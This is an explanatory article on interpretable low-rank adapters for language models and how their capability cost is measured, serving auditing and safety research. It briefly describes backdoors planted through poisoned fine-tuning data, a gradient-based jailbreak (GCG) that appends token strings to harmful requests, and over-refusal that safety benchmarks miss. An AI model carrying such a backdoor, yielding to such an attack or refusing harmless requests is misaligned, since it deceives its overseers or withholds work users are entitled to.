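# Interpretable Low-Rank Adapters and Their Cost in Capability

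## What is a low-rank adapter, and why is it hard to interpret?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, which developers first set by training the model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do one job well. A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that holds all the changes from fine-tuning, leaving the original weights as they were.

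Developers can measure how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but they can't tell from the new weights what the model has learned. This is a safety problem, partly because they often can't verify where the fine-tuning data came from. A small number of poisoned examples can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and tests without the trigger will miss it. Several research groups have therefore built adapters with restrictions meant to let an auditor inspect what fine-tuning did. These restrictions can also make the model less capable, so the value of each depends on how much it helps an auditor and how much capability the model loses.

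### How LoRA works

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation as a way to adapt a model with fewer resources than full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the model for each task, and each copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes. They hypothesized that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model, and that a low-rank matrix could express it.

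Take one weight matrix W₀, which turns an input vector x into an output vector h. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a second path beside it:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The matrix A has r rows, each as long as the input x. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, each measuring how far x points along one row. The matrix B has r columns, each as long as the output. Multiplying these r numbers by B gives a sum of its columns, weighted by the numbers. The constant α scales the update. At the start of training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so the adapter initially leaves the model unchanged.

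The number r is the adapter's rank. Everything the adapter does passes through a bottleneck of r numbers, each of which is the activation of one adapter latent. A latent reads from one direction (its row of A) and writes to one direction (its column of B).

For one matrix, an adapter's size is its rank, r, times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). The full matrix's size is inputs times outputs. With 4,096 of each and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers and the full matrix has 16,777,216, or 128 times as many. An adapter usually covers many matrices. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) put rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices in every layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights, and trained 17.9 million numbers, or 0.19% of the total.

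Hu and colleagues designed the adapter to save memory and storage, not to be readable. After training, a developer can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and keep only the sum, so the adapter adds no time when the model runs. Anyone who has the original W₀ can subtract it from the sum to recover the product, but nobody can recover the particular A and B that training produced. This is the underlying reason adapters are hard to interpret.

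"Dense fine-tuning" can mean full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, but in work on sparse adapters "dense" describes an ordinary LoRA adapter, because all of its latents act on every token. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, compare their sparse adapter with a "dense LoRA" baseline, which is an ordinary adapter of the same rank in the same places. A sparse adapter could match this kind of baseline and still fall short of full fine-tuning. Reports differ on how far LoRA trails full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found LoRA level with full fine-tuning or better on the models they tried, while Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, start from the observation that LoRA does worse on safety benchmarks.

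### Features and sparse autoencoders

Interpreting an adapter means describing in words what its parts respond to and how they affect the model. The vocabulary comes from earlier work on the internals of ordinary models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces vectors of activations, and one running vector, the residual stream, carries results from layer to layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. If there is a direction for "this text is in French", the further the activation vector points along it, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. They admit that "feature" is hard to define, but for most purposes it can be thought of as a direction that stands for a recognisable concept.

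In language models, a neuron, meaning a single entry of an activation vector, usually holds more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one recognisable concept is called monosemantic.

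The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

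A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, separate network, and researchers train it to rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes a long list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on total activation that pushes most of the list to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and describe what these have in common, a job they now mostly give to another language model. Adding a multiple of a feature's column to the activations can also steer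 the model towards the concept.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of the compute, which shows that even an SAE this large leaves out information the model uses.

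### Why a dense adapter's latents have no fixed meaning

It would be natural to label adapter latents in the same way: find the texts on which latent 7 is most active and give it a name. For an ordinary adapter with more than one latent, this doesn't work, and the reason is two lines of algebra. Let M be any invertible r × r matrix. Because M⁻¹M is the identity,

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

The matrices BM⁻¹ and MA have the same shapes as B and A, so they form an adapter of the same rank. This adapter gives the same output on every input, and hence the same loss on every training example. But its latent activations are MAx instead of Ax, and M can be chosen to reorder, rotate, stretch or shear them.

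For example, suppose an adapter has two latents and a scaling factor of 1. Activations on medical text contain the direction p, and activations on computer code contain the direction q, where p and q are perpendicular unit vectors. Fine-tuning has taught the adapter to write u on medical tokens and v on code tokens. The obvious way to store this is to make p and q the rows of A, and u and v the columns of B. Now let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new rows of A are p + q and p − q, and the new columns of B are (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2.

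| | Medical token | Code token |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activations, first version | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Latent activations, second version | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Output of either version | u | v |
| First version with latent 1 deleted | nothing | v |
| Second version with latent 1 deleted | (u − v)/2 | (v − u)/2 |

An auditor given the first version will report one latent for medicine and one for code. An auditor given the second, which behaves identically, will report one latent that is active on both kinds of text and another that distinguishes them. Ablation, which means setting a latent to zero to see what behaviour disappears, can't settle which description is right, because zeroing latent 1 removes only the medical behaviour in the first version but damages both behaviours in the second.

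If M is a shear, deleting a latent can have a much worse effect. Latent 1 could write u − 100v on medical text while latent 2 writes 100v, so that the large terms cancel and leave u. Deleting latent 1 would then leave the model with 100v, a huge push in the direction meant for code. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves more generally that, depending on the factorisation, deleting a single latent can change the product BA by any amount from BA's smallest non-zero singular value upwards, even though the adapter before deletion is the same.

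Training ends with one particular A and B, but random starting values and the details of the optimiser determine which, because the fine-tuning loss is the same for all the alternatives. Researchers who work with adapter weights treat this ambiguity as a given. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) study networks that take adapters as input, and define a class of them whose outputs stay the same under every M. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) states that "rank indices carry no intrinsic identity", so anyone who wants to score individual latents must first break the symmetry.

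The product BA, the span of B's columns (the set of all outputs the adapter can produce) and the span of A's rows all stay the same when M changes. An auditor can therefore ask which *subspace* an adapter writes to, even though questions about single latents have no answer. One can also choose a standard factorisation after training. *W2T* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition of BA, which splits the product into perpendicular components ordered by size and doesn't depend on which A and B one starts from. This settles which components to look at, but it gives no reason to expect each one to match a concept. In the example above, if u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, the two singular values are equal, and the decomposition doesn't single out either of the auditors' two versions.

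At rank 1 the problem disappears, because M is a single non-zero number that can only rescale the latent or flip its sign. Two auditors will therefore agree on which tokens activate the latent most.

The meaning of a rank-1 latent may still be unclear. Masiak and colleagues argue that such a latent is polysemantic by construction, since one direction has to carry everything that was learned. That is a little strong for an adapter with a separate direction for each of hundreds of matrices, but there is still good reason to expect mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of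 the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Fine-tuning normally uses this same loss, so it can likewise favor a latent whose fixed direction represents several things at once.

### Four ways to constrain an adapter

The simplest remedy is to use very low rank. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of a model with 32 billion weights (the MLP is the part of each layer that holds the neurons). Each adapted matrix yields one number per token, for 448 numbers per token in all, and they treat the adapter as a "measurement device". An auditor can check which passages raise or lower each number. Ward and colleagues found that individual numbers were about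 as likely to be monosemantic as ordinary MLP neurons, which is a modest standard, since a single neuron can respond to both Korean and HTTP requests. The constraint may reduce capability because each matrix can change in only one direction.

Masiak and colleagues keep the adapter wide but limit how much of it acts at once. In their method, TopKLoRA, the latent activations pass through a ReLU, and then only the k largest stay on for that token, for instance 8 out of 64. Both steps treat the latents one by one, so an arbitrary M would now change the output. According to Masiak and colleagues, the only changes that still leave the output the same are reordering the latents and rescaling all of them together. The auditor's job here is to find a circuit, a set of latents that together produce a given behaviour, and delete it without retraining the model. Masiak and colleagues treat latents as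 unlabelled parts and leave open whether a person could say what any one of them means. The developer also can't merge the adapter into W₀, because no fixed matrix reproduces a calculation with a ReLU and a selection step in the middle.

A stricter approach lets fine-tuning adjust only known features. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) freezes the model and an SAE at one of the model's layers. Its adapter takes the activations as input and outputs a list with one entry per SAE feature. A positive entry raises the feature, a negative entry lowers it, and most entries are zero. The SAE's frozen decoder turns the list into a vector, which is added to the activations. Because the features can be labeled before fine-tuning starts, an auditor can list the concepts that training has raised or lowered. The auditor can also switch off a whole category, such as formatting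 features, to see how much of the result depended on it.

All this relies on the dictionary, which depends partly on the random seed used to train it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did, even though that group spanned much the same subspace from run to run. This is a milder form of the adapter problem, in which the subspace is stable but the choice of directions within it is arbitrary. It is milder partly because the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions.

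The dictionary may also lack features that fine-tuning needs. Prasanth K measured how ordinary LoRA adapters changed the activations of Gemma-2-9B and passed these changes through SAEs trained on the original model. At all six layers and all four ranks tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the change itself, so outputting zero would have been more accurate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the SAEs had learned to reconstruct whole activation vectors, and a difference between two vectors is an unfamiliar input for them. Still, it suggests that an unrestricted adapter often changes activations along directions that nobody has labeled yet, which an adapter limited to known features can't use.

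The remaining option is to confine training to chosen directions. Wang and colleagues look for SAE features whose activity differs between safe and unsafe responses, and build a low-dimensional "safety subspace" from their decoder directions. They then initialize B to a basis of that subspace. They focus on B because it determines which directions an adapter can write to, and they cite earlier work in which leaving A random did little harm. They argue that ordinary LoRA has to learn the safety-relevant directions without guidance, in a space where superposition has mixed them with unrelated concepts. The approach appeals to auditors because it offers a limit on fine-tuning that can be agreed in advance. For example, if training was supposed to affect refusals, the update should lie in the subspace for refusals.

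Confining B to a subspace helps because the span of B's columns is one of the few properties that don't depend on M. Wang and colleagues blend the feature directions into perpendicular axes in two steps, so a column of B generally corresponds to a mixture of SAE features, and labels apply to the subspace as a whole rather than to individual columns. B starts in the subspace but can drift out during training. An optional penalty discourages this by pushing the model's activations to stay inside the subspace, but doesn't rule it out.

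## What counts as a loss of capability?

Constraining an adapter limits the updates that training can make, which may make the model less capable. Whether researchers find a loss depends on what they measure, what they compare the model with, and how small a difference their tests can detect.

### Must a constraint cost anything?

Lowering an adapter's rank or confining B to chosen directions can raise the lowest achievable training loss or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it, because every update the constrained adapter can make is also possible without the constraint. For example, a rank-1 adapter is a rank-16 adapter in which fifteen columns of B are zero, and full fine-tuning can make any change that a rank-16 adapter can.

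Users care about new examples, though, and there the argument fails, because a model with more freedom can also fit accidents of its training data. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) bounds how far a trained adapter's loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss:

excess loss ≤ approximation error + Õ(rd/n)

Here r is the rank, d the dimension of the layer, n the number of training examples, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term, the approximation error, would remain even with unlimited data, because no adapter of rank r expresses the ideal update exactly. Going from rank 16 to rank 1 raises the first term by an amount that depends on the task and divides the second by 16. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) derives slower growth with rank for adapters with random factors. The gap between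 training loss and loss on new data grows as √r/√n, so the same change would divide it by four. Such bounds show how a constraint could help, especially when the fine-tuning set is small, but they don't guarantee an improvement.

The containment argument doesn't cover sparse adapters, because their ReLU and selection step make them nonlinear. But a TopKLoRA adapter with 64 latents, of which 8 may be active, can reproduce any dense adapter of rank 8. For each dense latent that reads direction a and writes direction b, the sparse adapter needs two latents, one that reads a and writes b, and one that reads −a and writes −b. At most one of each pair is positive on any token, so at most 8 latents are active, the selection step removes nothing, and the two adapters give identical outputs. The sparse adapter's best training loss therefore can't be worse than the rank-8 adapter's. The sparse adapter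 and a dense adapter of rank 64 can each represent functions that the other can't, and no theorem establishes which should perform better.

Two results hint that nonlinearity can help. *AuroRA* (2025) proves that an adapter with a learned nonlinear layer in its bottleneck can come closer to a target update than any linear adapter of the same rank, although training might not find that solution. In *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?*, Okonkwo, Castellanos and colleagues (2026) set weak latent activations to zero, which left an average of 8.6 of 32 latents active per token. Their adapter beat ordinary LoRA by 2.2 to 3.2 points with no extra trainable weights. They argue that the weak activations carried only cross-talk between latents.

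### Three measures

Write S for a model's score on some benchmark where higher is better. The *capability gap* is the simplest measure of loss:

capability gap = S(comparator) − S(constrained adapter)

The comparator must have the same training data, and the gap means little unless the comparator is named. The *recovered fraction* uses full fine-tuning as the standard and asks how much of its improvement an adapter also achieves:

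recovered fraction = [S(adapter) − S(base)] / [S(full fine-tuning) − S(base)]

*Retention* applies after an ablation, and measures how much of the adapter's own improvement is left. Masiak and colleagues define it as:

retention = [S(ablated) − S(base)] / [S(intact) − S(base)]

Suppose a base model scores 40, full fine-tuning brings it to 70, a dense adapter to 67 and a constrained adapter to 64. Deleting a backdoor from the constrained adapter lowers its score to 63. The capability gap is 3 points against the dense adapter and 6 against full fine-tuning. The recovered fraction is 24/30, or 80%, and retention is 23/24, or 96%. High retention is not evidence of a small capability gap, because an adapter that improved the base model by only one point and kept that point after the deletion would have a retention of 100%.

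Both ratios become unreliable when the denominator is small. If full fine-tuning improves the base model by 2 points, a 1-point error in the adapter's score moves the recovered fraction by 50 percentage points. Masiak and colleagues note that their retention scores are less precise for the largest model they tested, because the adapter improved it less. On safety tests the denominator can be negative, because fine-tuning often makes a model less safe. There is then no improvement to recover, and the plain gap in points is the better measure.

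### Choosing a comparator

In *Each Rank Could be an Expert* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a small trained router picks 8 of an adapter's 64 latents for each token. On a mixture of language tasks with Llama-2-7B, this sparse adapter averaged 58.8. A dense adapter of rank 64 averaged 57.8, and a dense adapter of rank 8, which has the same number of active latents, averaged 52.9. If the sparse adapter had scored 55, a paper could have reported either a loss against the rank-64 adapter or a gain over the rank-8 one.

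Matching the number of trainable weights would give a third answer. The router has as many weights as A, so for a square weight matrix the sparse adapter is 50% larger than a dense adapter of equal rank. A dense adapter the same size as the sparse one would have rank 96. TopKLoRA has no router, so the equal-rank baseline that Masiak and colleagues use also matches it on trainable weights, but has about eight times as many active latents. Matching rank is a more demanding comparison than matching active latents, because the sparse adapter can represent any dense adapter of rank 8.

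The right baseline depends on the decision it informs. Comparing the constrained adapter with a dense one of equal rank isolates the effect of sparsity, which is useful to a researcher. A developer needs to know how the constrained adapter compares with what they would otherwise use, whether that is full fine-tuning or the best dense adapter of any rank that they have the resources to train.

A comparator can also be weak because nobody tuned it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. They then tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants, and the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. One variant, PiSSA, starts A and B from the largest components of the original weight matrix. In one set of mathematics runs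 with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA scored 13.7% and ordinary LoRA 9.1% at a low learning rate, but at a high one PiSSA scored 15.5% and ordinary LoRA 19.8%. With each at its best learning rate, the scores were 20.7% and 20.5%. None of the nine variants was built for interpretability, but a constrained adapter changes training at least as much as PiSSA does, so a learning rate carried over from ordinary LoRA could create a capability gap or hide one.

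### What safety tests measure

Most safety benchmarks are lists of harmful requests, scored by how often or how fully a model complies. AdvBench has 520 requests. HEx-PHI has 330, in categories based on AI companies' usage policies, and a second language model, called the judge, rates each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. StrongREJECT has 313, and its grader scores a refusal as zero and any other reply by how specific and convincing it is, so vague or useless answers score low.

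The scoring method matters as much as the requests. Researchers often score AdvBench by searching replies for refusal phrases such as "I can't help". Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) did this in their paper on *CSULoRA*, a method for repairing adapters after unsafe fine-tuning, and acknowledged that a phrase search doesn't show whether a reply is harmful. If a constraint damages a model so badly that it writes gibberish, a phrase search will count every reply as a successful attack, because none contains a refusal. A judge of harmfulness will count the same replies as safe. The same loss of capability could therefore look like a loss of safety on one test and a gain on another.

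GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is an attack that researchers can run on any of these lists. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens until the model is likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is". It chooses swaps using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. This complicates comparisons with sparse adapters, because a selection step passes no gradient through the latents it switches off. A lower success rate for GCG might then mean that the search had less gradient information, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check.

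None of these tests measures over-refusal. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, so a constraint could appear to improve safety when it has only made the model refuse more often. XSTest checks for this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A safety comparison needs prompts like these alongside the harmful requests.

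A model's score on a general capability test can also rise while the model becomes less safe. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of them unsafe. With ordinary LoRA, the model's average score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 73.6% to 83.0%, while its rate of compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench rose from 2.7% to 60.6%.

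### What instruction-following tests measure

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark that a short program can score. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using a keyword three times or avoiding commas. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions it follows. Both have a strict and a loose version. The loose version checks the reply again after removing formatting marks and the first or last line, so an opening like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. This second check can also wrongly pass a reply that broke a word limit.

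Because IFEval is designed for automatic marking, it doesn't measure whether an answer is any good. If a prompt asks for an essay without commas, a one-word reply still follows the comma rule. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFEval has no constraints on content, and that its constraints apply to the whole reply rather than to a particular part. Models can also learn to follow its small set of rules without learning to follow new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which uses constraints that models are unlikely to have practised, and found that most models overfit to the familiar ones.

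MT-Bench covers more of what users want. It has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a judge model marks the answers out of 10. Judge models have weaknesses, including a bias toward longer answers, and a single mark can combine several qualities. For their retention scores, Masiak and colleagues used a judge that gave one mark from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, factuality, coherence and instruction following, so an adapter that lost some accuracy but became more fluent could keep the same mark.

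A more basic problem is that some measures barely respond to fine-tuning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues first planned to test usefulness on general instructions and dialogue summaries, as earlier work had. They planned to score the replies with BERTScore, which measures a reply's similarity to a reference answer. In preliminary experiments the base and fine-tuned models got similar scores, so the team switched to IFEval. When a measure barely separates those two models, almost any adapter would match full fine-tuning on it, including one that had learned nothing. A small capability gap is informative only if the model used for comparison has clearly improved on the base model.

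IFEval doesn't always pass this check. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, Zou (2026) tested whether an adapter's label predicts which abilities improve. For the main comparison, Zou ran a base model alone and with each of two LoRA adapters, one trained on numerical reasoning and the other on following instructions, on tests of both abilities.

| | Numerical benchmark | IFEval, instruction level | IFEval, prompt level |
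|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.3% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| Reasoning adapter | 30.9% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Instruction adapter | 63.2% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

The instruction adapter scored much higher than the base model on the numerical benchmark but lower on IFEval. Zou repeated the comparison with other models, seeds and LoRA settings, and summarised each run by subtracting the gain on IFEval from the gain on the numerical benchmark. This difference averaged 51 points over five seeds on Qwen3-8B at rank 16, and was positive for all but one combination of model and settings. However, the difference can be positive even when IFEval improves, as it would be for an adapter that gained 50 points on the numerical benchmark and 5 on IFEval.

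The drop on IFEval is weak evidence that instruction tuning does harm. Zou doesn't state how many prompts the test used, but it can't have been all 541, because no whole number of successes out of 541 rounds to 14.3%. The three prompt-level scores match 7, 5 and 4 successes out of 28. If there were 28 prompts, the instruction adapter failed on three more than the base model, and chance could produce a difference of about 20 points. On IFBench, the instruction adapter scored 1 to 3 points below the base model for each of three models, also within the range of chance. It scored higher than the base model on FollowBench, a broader test.

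Other work supports the more modest conclusion that an adapter labelled "instruction-tuned" may not improve on IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that selecting better training examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval. The content of the examples seems to matter more than the label, since the adapters in *CSULoRA*, which were trained mostly on instructions with checkable constraints, did gain 8 to 9 points on IFEval.

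### How small a loss can a test detect?

Suppose a dense adapter and a constrained one each follow all the instructions on about 70% of 540 IFEval prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that researchers might have written. The standard error of a score s on n prompts is then √(s(1 − s)/n), which here is 1.97 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard errors combine as

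√(1.97² + 1.97²) = 2.79 points

and 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times this, or about 5.5 points either way. Two equally good adapters could easily score 68% and 72%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two different models.

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two adapters match. If the constrained adapter scores 3 points lower and the 95% interval for its true loss runs from −2.5 to 8.5 points, the result isn't significant, but the loss could still be serious. To show a match, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests,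 and compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the method finds no difference where none exists. With a tolerance of 2 points, showing a match between two independent scores near 70% would require about 4,000 prompts for each score, even if the observed difference were zero.

Both adapters normally answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends pairing the scores by taking the difference on each prompt and then averaging. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the margin in the example from 5.5 points to 3.9 without adding prompts, though that would still be too wide to establish a match within 2 points.

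A paired test compares two trained adapters. It doesn't show that one method is better than another, because retraining an adapter with a different random seed changes the result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Two of the scores are close, so the low one may reflect an occasional training failure more than steady noise, but three runs are too few to tell. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports smaller variation between seeds, about the same size as the variation due to the choice of test items. Paired tests on individual items in that study detected some differences between models, but these disappeared once the analysis allowed for seeds.

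In the IFEval example, if scores also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin for comparing single runs would grow from 5.5 points to 7.8. Running more seeds reduces the part of that margin due to training, but reducing the part due to the test takes a paired comparison or more prompts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from the variation in their three runs that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40, both more than they had the resources to run.

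## How far do ordinary and sparse adapters trail full fine-tuning?

An ordinary LoRA adapter can match full fine-tuning if it has enough capacity for its training data, is applied to the right weight matrices and is trained at a suitable learning rate. If any of these conditions isn't met, the adapter can fall behind even without an interpretability constraint. A researcher who adds one may then blame it for a loss that was already there. Researchers have also made adapters sparse to save memory or computing time, often with little loss of capability, but this kind of sparsity doesn't make an adapter interpretable.

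### When does rank limit an adapter?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, training on about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text in the other. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new domain than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their existing abilities.

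In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, which describes when low-rank adapters match full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset for instruction following and another for reasoning. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. High-rank adapters had almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters started on that curve too, but improved more slowly after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

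Thinking Machines Lab attributes the lag to small adapters running out of capacity. Earlier research had found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical training text contains about 1 bit per token that the model couldn't already predict. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, so it could store about 6 million bits and memorise about 6 million tokens. A rank-16 adapter could memorise about 100 million. Frankle and colleagues' larger setting uses 20 billion tokens, about 200 times the rank-16 adapter's capacity. The estimate is rough because learning a general rule takes less capacity than memorising every example of it. The company can't yet predict exactly where an adapter will start to lag.

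Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. The company tested a version in which the model writes its own answers and each answer earns a single reward at the end. That reward carries only about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of weights in the rank-1 adapter. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on these problems to within the noise in the results.

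Raising the rank doesn't close every gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did so. But Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices, although the two had about the same number of weights. Adapting both sets of matrices was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone. Large batches, in which the model processes many examples before each update, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank, though both did best with small batches.

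The learning rate may be the easiest thing to get wrong when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so giving both the same rate handicaps at least one of them. Before attributing a capability gap to an interpretability constraint, researchers should check whether a dense adapter on the same matrices, with its own tuned learning rate, shows the same gap.

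Thinking Machines Lab judged its supervised training by loss, which doesn't directly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or follows instructions. Benchmark results are more mixed. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with ten methods that use fewer resources, averaging each result over three seeds. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, rank-16 LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 3 to 6 points on three tests of logical reasoning. With Llama 3 8B, it trailed by less than 2 points on two tests, and with smaller language models it beat full fine-tuning on some tests.

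LoRA and full fine-tuning may change a model in different ways even when their scores match. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions. LoRA tends to add what they call intruder dimensions, large components unlike any in the original matrix. Models with more intruder dimensions tend to do worse on the task they were originally trained for. An auditor who fully understood a dense adapter would therefore know what that adapter does, but not necessarily what full fine-tuning on the same data would have done.

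### Is rank 1 enough for safety training?

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Training a model to reason this way often makes it less safe, so developers may follow it with safety training. The safety training can damage the model's reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

*LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested whether LoRA could avoid this tax. The main experiments used the versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. The training data, DirectRefusal, pair each harmful request with the thought "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained either all the weights for five epochs (passes through the data) or a rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices for ten, and tested the model after every epoch.

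The safety test used 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, marked the replies as safe or unsafe. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval+ and MBPP+).

At both sizes, full fine-tuning made the model safe but clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made it about as safe and kept most or all of the reasoning:

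| | Reasoning after LoRA, against the original model | Safety after LoRA, against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Best checkpoints higher on every test | About 0.03 lower on average |
| 14B | Slightly lower on every test | Comparable |

The safety score runs from 0 to 1. Xue and Mirzasoleiman define it as the share of harmful replies, but this seems to be a mistake, because higher scores mean safer models in their plots. A difference of 0.03 is about nine of the 310 requests. Chance alone could separate two equally safe models by about 0.034 if both scored near 0.95. The pattern was the same on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests.

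These results are poor evidence for Wang and colleagues' starting premise that LoRA lags behind full fine-tuning on safety. LoRA did slightly worse on safety only in the smaller model. It preserved far more of that model's reasoning ability, so a developer who cares about both safety and reasoning would probably choose LoRA.

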